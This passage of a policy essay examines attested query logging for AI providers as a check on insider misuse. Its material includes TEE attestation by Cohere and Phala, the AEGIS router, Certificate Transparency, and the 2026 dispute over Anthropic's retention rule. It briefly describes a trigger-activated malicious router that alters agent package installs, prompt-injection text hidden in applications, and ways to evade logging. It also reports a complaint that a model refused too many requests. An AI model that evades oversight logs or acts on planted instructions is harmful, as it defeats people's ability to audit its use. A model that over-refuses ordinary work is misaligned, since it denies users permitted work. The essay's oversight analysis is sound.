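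Cohere wrote both the proxy and the server software, and the approved measurements come from builds of that software. On AMD machines, the proxy downloads new lists of approved measurements from a public repository and installs them after checking their signatures. According to Cohere, this check ties each list to a public transparency log. If Cohere used this system to prove query logging and then approved a version of the server software that doesn't log queries, the customer's proxy would presumably accept it, though anyone watching the transparency log could see the change.

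The protected models that the company Phala offered through OpenRouter in 2025 left more of the checking to the customer. Phala's *Secure, Privacy & Verifiable LLMs with GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter!* (2025) explains that a client can request an attestation report from a separate address, verify it, and then start sending queries. The system also signs each answer, but in Phala's example the client has to make another request to get the signature. The sample query is a single command that sends the prompt without checking anything, so a developer who copied it would get an answer even if the server could not pass attestation.

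Neither Cohere's documentation nor Phala's post gives figures for how many customers verify a server or how often a client has refused one. Cohere's customers probably check far more often, because they get the check without having to write it. This is a guess from how the two services work.

### Why check before sending the request?

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the danger of attesting a router too late. A router, also called a gateway, is a service like OpenRouter. It sees the full text of every request, including any passwords. It can also alter the model's reply, for example by changing the name of a software package that a coding agent is about to install. If the client attests the router only after sending a password, the router already has the password when the check fails.

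Testing the router with sample requests may not help, because a malicious router can wait for a particular word or a certain number of requests before it misbehaves. Xie and colleagues therefore built AEGIS, a router whose measured code passes requests and replies along unchanged. A small program on the client's side verifies the measurement and the router's certificate before sending the request.

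According to Xie and colleagues, existing attested routers, including Phala's, check attestation only after the client has sent the request. AEGIS avoids this while adding only about 6 ms per request on the local machine. The part of AEGIS that handles readable text has only 851 lines of code, which makes it practical to inspect. In a small trial, two AI coding agents searched the code for ten faults that the researchers had planted. One found eight and the other found all ten.

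Whether a client checks attestation before or after sending a query probably matters less for logging than for secrecy. A customer who discovers that a server failed to log one query has not lost a secret, and can still stop paying the provider. But a customer who already has a useful answer may be tempted to ignore the warning. If clients check before sending, the provider gets no business from a server that fails, and the proposal relies on that pressure.

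AEGIS attests only the router and assumes the provider is honest, so it would not prove that an AI provider logs queries. But Xie and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require router attestation before any of its requests go through a router. A business could adopt a similar rule for providers, so that employees would not each have to decide whether to refuse a service that fails attestation.

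### How browsers made public logging compulsory

Web browsers already refuse connections because a log record is missing. A secure website presents visitors with a certificate, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that links the site's name to an encryption key. A careless or dishonest authority could issue a certificate for a bank's website to a thief, who could use it to impersonate the bank.

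Certificate Transparency makes such certificates easier to discover. The authority submits each new certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp, similar to a log receipt, that commits the log to including the certificate. The browser rejects any certificate that doesn't come with enough timestamps from approved logs.

Chrome requires logging for publicly trusted certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and Apple's systems require it for those issued after 15 October 2018. Firefox followed in 2025. The rules covered new certificates, so websites did not all have to replace their old ones on the same day. An AI client could similarly phase in a logging rule by applying it first to newly released models.

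Browser makers decide which logs to accept. For example, a log's timestamps can satisfy Apple's policy only after Apple has accepted the log into its programme and at least 74 more days have passed. A certificate authority cannot avoid the rule by setting up its own log and declaring it trustworthy.

The rule works because a certificate that major browsers reject is almost useless to a website. Certificate authorities therefore have to log the certificates they sell, even if website owners and visitors do not care about public logging. The check also takes little work, because the timestamps can come with the certificate and the browser does not need to contact the log.

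But this check is weaker than the proposal would need. In a personal blog post, Sachde points out that browsers do not confirm that every timestamp corresponds to a real log entry. They trust the logs' operators to keep their promises, and require timestamps from two logs to reduce the risk, though two dishonest operators could still cooperate. Sachde suggests running the logs on protected hardware, as CORDE does, to reduce the need for this trust.

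### Who could refuse on behalf of AI customers?

No company seems to control access to AI APIs the way browser makers control access to websites. Almost everyone reaches websites through a few browsers, but a business can query an AI provider with its own software. The possibilities below are inferences from how companies sell AI models now.

| Who could require the check? | Whose queries would it cover? | Main difficulty |
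|---|---|---|
| The provider, in its official client library | Developers who use the library | The provider could remove the check in an update |
| A gateway such as OpenRouter | Customers who buy through the gateway | It would lose sales of any model that failed, and customers could go directly to the provider |
| A cloud company that sells access to the model | Customers of that cloud | It may not want to lose a popular model |
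| A phone or operating system maker | AI features built into its devices | Other apps could still contact the provider directly |
| A large buyer | Its own staff and software | Its spending may be too small to influence the provider |

The official library would be the easiest place to put the check, since many developers already install it. But the provider normally writes the library, and a leader who could order engineers to remove the logging code could also order them to remove the check. If the library were open source, independent developers might notice the change. They would then have to persuade other customers to keep using the old version, which might stop working when the provider next changed its API.

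People who use an AI chatbot on a website have even less protection. The provider sends them the page's code each time they visit, so it can change the client at any time. Apple noted in 2024 that browsers had no widely deployed way to confirm that an online service was running unmodified software.

Gateways and cloud companies are more independent of the AI provider. A gateway could verify each provider's servers and stop sending requests to any that failed, which would cover thousands of small customers who would never verify the servers themselves. Customers would have to trust the gateway to do this unless they could verify the gateway itself through attestation, as with AEGIS. Cloud companies could make attested logging a condition for offering a model, but some also sell their own models and would have a conflict of interest, as Google would in judging whether Gemini passed.

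Large buyers have the clearest authority over their own requests. A bank could block direct connections to AI providers and route all its staff's queries through a client it controlled. It could take the reference values from an auditor instead of the provider. If several large buyers shared a client and an auditor, a provider that failed the check would lose all their business at once. This would come closest to the position of the browser makers, but rival companies would have to agree on a rule and keep to it even when a provider with a better model failed the check.

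A customer who checks attestation by hand can forget, or make an exception for a model they badly want. Refusal works much better as a default, but it constrains the provider only if someone other than the provider controls that default. Browser makers control the default for certificates, and Apple controls it for the servers it rents from Google. In the AI services described here, the default refusals protect the sender's privacy and don't depend on whether the provider logs queries.

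## Do customers want their queries logged?

Refusing servers without logging would become the default only if someone wanted it. In 2026, several large customers objected when Anthropic began storing what they sent to its strongest models. Their dispute is the best available evidence of how customers feel about having their queries logged, but nobody in it was offering proof of logging, so applying it to this proposal is an inference.

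### The dispute over retention

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for general use, and introduced its 30-day retention rule. The rule didn't affect people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic said it already stored for safety purposes. But Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that it overrode businesses' existing zero-data-retention agreements.

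The next day, Babu reported for Reuters, citing The Verge, that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. They were concerned about customer data and confidential information. Anthropic could also keep text for up to two years if its safety systems flagged it. The technology site Techzine reported that Fable 5 was missing from Microsoft's internal model catalogue, although other Claude models were still there.

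Microsoft kept selling Fable 5 to its customers. Its subsidiary GitHub (2026) offered the model through Copilot, a coding assistant, with a notice about retention. The model was off by default for business customers, and an administrator who turned it on accepted the retention rule. On 12 June, GitHub suspended Fable 5 for all Copilot users after an announcement from Anthropic, so the difference between Microsoft's staff and its Copilot customers lasted only a few days.

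Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* described the restriction as temporary, but there appears to be no public report on whether Microsoft lifted it. In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained to Copilot engineers that Fable refused too many requests, according to Business Today's *'It doesn't make sense'*. The engineers may have used Fable, but Nadella was complaining about its answers, not about what Anthropic stored.

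Microsoft may have had other reasons to limit its staff's use of a competitor's product. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* mentions that the company had recently been cancelling internal licences for Anthropic's coding tool and moving developers to its own, though TechRadar thinks this was probably unrelated.

In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quoted this prediction on 19 August. The same day, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention for its frontier models, arguing that retention by the provider conflicts with many organisations' security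 obligations and their commitments to the people they serve.

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on the need to look across conversations but differed over who should hold the text in the meantime.

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets businesses hold the records themselves. Anthropic also gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable until the new system was ready. A September notice from GitHub (2026) says this exemption lasts until the end of the year, after which those customers must use the new system. Anthropic's *Covered Models* adds that the exemption is for a customer's own internal applications, and that 30 days' retention remains the default.

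The public beta opened on 23 November. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), customers could use it directly through Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's clouds, but support for Microsoft's was "coming soon".

OpenAI's offer can't have been the only reason Anthropic changed course. Anthropic did so 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, but security chiefs from large banks had already spent months working with Anthropic on the new system.

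### What did the customers object to?

Customers mostly objected to Anthropic holding and reading the text. Help Net Security reports that they accepted the need for review but wanted to choose the reviewer. Anthropic gives a similar account of its talks with businesses. If Anthropic stored their text, many would have to notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules about storing sensitive data. Some also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, inside information or drug-safety reports, and their own staff already have the training and clearance to read such material.

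Many of these businesses had long monitored their own employees for signs of insider threats, and they wanted help monitoring AI agents the same way. Many were willing to store the text for the same 30 days once they could hold it themselves. Wells Fargo said the new system gave it exactly what it had asked for.

That endorsement deserves some caution because Anthropic published it to promote its own product. Help Net Security also notes that the businesses consulted were a self-selected group of large buyers. A company that wanted no records would have had little reason to take part.

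It is unclear how many sales Anthropic lost because of the rule. The rule evidently did not ruin its business, since according to Metz the company held the largest initial public offering in history in November. But by then Anthropic had relaxed the rule for the customers most likely to leave.

A tamper-evident log would raise some of the same concerns, depending on what it contained. The comparison below is an inference from the customers' stated objections.

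| Customer's concern | Log of hashes | Log of encrypted text that outside trustees can open |
|---|---|---|
| Another company holds confidential text | It holds only hashes, account names and times | It holds the text, but cannot read it |
| The provider's staff could read the text | They could not | They could not without the trustees |
| The provider could keep flagged text for two years | The hashes would stay in the log permanently | The text could outlast any deletion date unless the trustees destroyed the keys |

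Microsoft's lawyers would probably have worried much less about a log of query hashes, but hashes are much less useful for exposing a coup. The provider could log hashes for customers and encrypted text for its own staff, which would spare customers most of the drawbacks of logging. But an executive could then open a customer account under another name to keep the text of their queries out of the log.

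The proposal needs customers to refuse a provider that records too little. Nothing reported about the dispute describes a customer doing that.

### Who might want proof of logging?

Some buyers have their own reasons to want a record of their queries. A company disputing a bill, for example, could use signed receipts for each of its calls, which billing systems such as TokenProv are meant to provide. It would not need to know whether the provider had logged anyone else's calls.

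A regulated firm may want proof that the provider also logs queries the firm doesn't know about. Anthropic says that criminals have misused its models with credentials stolen from businesses. Help Net Security explains that these thefts are hard to spot because each request made with a stolen key looks ordinary on its own. A bank has receipts only for its own staff's queries, so it would want evidence that the log contains every query made from its account, including a thief's.

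An attested server with mandatory logging could provide that evidence. This may be the best commercial reason for a provider to build one, but that is an inference, and no bank appears to have asked for such a server.

The bank might not care, though, if the approved program exempted the provider's executives from logging, because the bank's own records would still be complete.

Insurers might also want reliable records before paying for damage caused by an AI agent. If they charged lower premiums to firms whose AI provider keeps attested logs, firms would have a financial reason to choose such a provider. This is a guess about how insurers might act.

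### Defending a decision about a grant

Public agencies sometimes have to justify their decisions to people they turned down. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a way to do this when a funding agency uses an AI model to help score applications. Applicants who knew exactly how the model scored them could write for the model instead of proposing better research, but if everything is secret, a rejected applicant can't tell whether the agency followed its own rules.

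Bicakci's system would create a signed record of each evaluation:

1. The agency hashes the applicant's original file. It then removes hidden text and other possible attempts to instruct the model, reports anything suspicious it found, and hashes the cleaned version.
2. A TEE loads the model, the scoring rubric and the prompt template. Its measurement covers all three.
3. An independent verifier compares the measurement with reference values that the agency signed and put in a transparency log when it adopted its policy.
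4. The model scores the cleaned application inside the TEE.
5. The TEE signs a bundle containing the scores, the measurement, a trusted timestamp and the hashes of the original file, the cleaned file, the model's full input and its output.
6. The agency puts the bundle in a tamper-evident log and gives it to a human panel, which makes the final decision.

If a rejected applicant suspects that the agency used an old rubric or changed the score afterwards, an appeal board could check the signatures, compare the file's hash with the application, and confirm that the measurement matches the published reference values. It could do this without showing the applicant the model or the rubric.

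The bundle would not show that the score was fair, because a biased model or a bad rubric would pass every check as long as it was the approved one. Bicakci also warns of a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the reference values, and would prefer a regulator or another independent body to maintain them. The paper is a proposal and reports no deployment or performance tests.

It also seems to leave room for an agency to evaluate the same application several times and keep only the score it wants. The bundle enters the log after it leaves the TEE, so someone could discard it first. Suppose a borderline application has a 30% chance of failing each time, because the model's answers vary. If the agency runs it 10 times, the chance of getting at least one failing score is:

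1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97, or 97%

Mandatory logging would fix this, because the TEE would not release a score until it had a log receipt. The appeal board would then see all 10 evaluations. Bicakci does not discuss this attack, so both the problem and the remedy are inferences from the design.

An honest agency would have a good reason to pay for that kind of logging, since it could then prove to the board that it had not picked a convenient score. However, the board would need a complete record only of the agency's evaluations and would have no reason to ask who else had used the model.

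### Why would a customer pay to have other people's queries logged?

Most customers would find proof about their own account worth paying for, but proof about everyone's use mainly benefits the public. If logging prevents a coup, it protects the provider's customers, its competitors' customers and people who have never used AI, so a customer who pays for that protection gets only a small part of it.

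An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose 1,000 businesses each spend $1 million a year on a model from a provider that does not prove logging. A rival provider can prove that it logs every query, including its executives', but its model is slightly worse. For each business that switches, the yearly effects are:

- The worse model costs the business $50,000.
- Proof about its own queries is worth $10,000 to the business.
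- The switch puts pressure on the old provider to start logging, which is worth $200,000 to the public as a whole.

Assume that half of the public benefit goes to people outside this group, and that the 1,000 businesses share the other half equally. Each business then gains $100 from each switch. A business that switches alone gets:

$10,000 + $100 − $50,000 = −$39,900

The business stays with its old provider, even though its switch would have made everyone together better off by $160,000:

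$10,000 + $200,000 − $50,000 = $160,000

The example assumes that every switch adds the same amount of pressure. But the old provider might ignore a few departures and give in only after losing many customers. A business's expected gain from switching would then depend on its chance of being the customer whose departure makes the provider give in. If logging were worth $100,000 to each business and that chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected gain would again be $100.

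### What would change the choice?

#### A joint commitment

If all 1,000 businesses switched together, each would gain $100 from every one of the switches:

$10,000 + (1,000 × $100) − $50,000 = $60,000

A smaller group could also benefit from the agreement. With 400 members, each would break even, and every additional member would make all of them better off. But a member would still gain $39,900 by leaving and going back to the better model if the others stayed, so the agreement would need a penalty larger than that.

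Large buyers have already bargained together over AI records. Help Net Security reports that eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked with Anthropic on what a bank would need before it could run the strongest models. This is encouraging for joint commitments, but each bank was protecting its own data and would probably bargain less hard over records of queries by Anthropic's executives.

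#### A default

Suppose a company's cloud service blocks models that lack proof of logging unless senior management approves an exception, and the legal and security reviews for an exception cost $45,000. Excluding that cost, staying with the old provider is worth $39,900 more to the company than switching. The reviews cost more than that, so the company switches.

GitHub set a default of this kind for Fable, although it protected customers who did not want their queries retained. The model stayed off until an administrator accepted the retention rule. GitHub could instead keep a model off by default until its provider proved that it logged every query. An administrator who wanted the model could presumably still turn it on in a few minutes, so the default would mainly affect companies that didn't care much which model they used.

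#### A contract term

A contract could make the provider pay when its servers fail the check. If each customer in the example were owed a refund of $50,000 for any year in which that happened, removing the logging code would cost the provider:

1,000 × $50,000 = $50 million a year

Customers could keep the better model, and the refund would give them a selfish reason to run the check. The contract would have to require the provider to log all use, including by its staff. If it covered only the customer's own queries, the provider could leave its executives' queries unlogged without owing anyone a refund. A small customer would have little chance of getting such a term, and the provider might raise its prices to cover the risk.

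#### A buyer that counts the public benefit

A government department might reasonably count the whole $200,000, because its job is to serve the public. By that calculation, switching alone would be worth $160,000. Governments are also more likely than most customers to worry about a coup. A department that badly needed the best model might still make an exception.

#### A cheaper switch

If the worse model cost the business only $10,000 instead of $50,000, switching alone would be worth $100, and no agreement would be necessary. Attested logging itself may cost that little. In benchmarks, protection slowed well-configured servers by only 1–3%, and 1% of the example's $1 million budget is $10,000. A customer would probably accept that cost if its existing provider added logging to the same model, but giving up a better model costs much more.

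Providers could remove that sacrifice by all agreeing to log, or a law could require them to. Customers would then have no unlogged model to choose. Much like the business in the example, Anthropic feared acting alone. It worried that competitors would not follow its retention rule, and OpenAI's announcement showed that the worry was justified.
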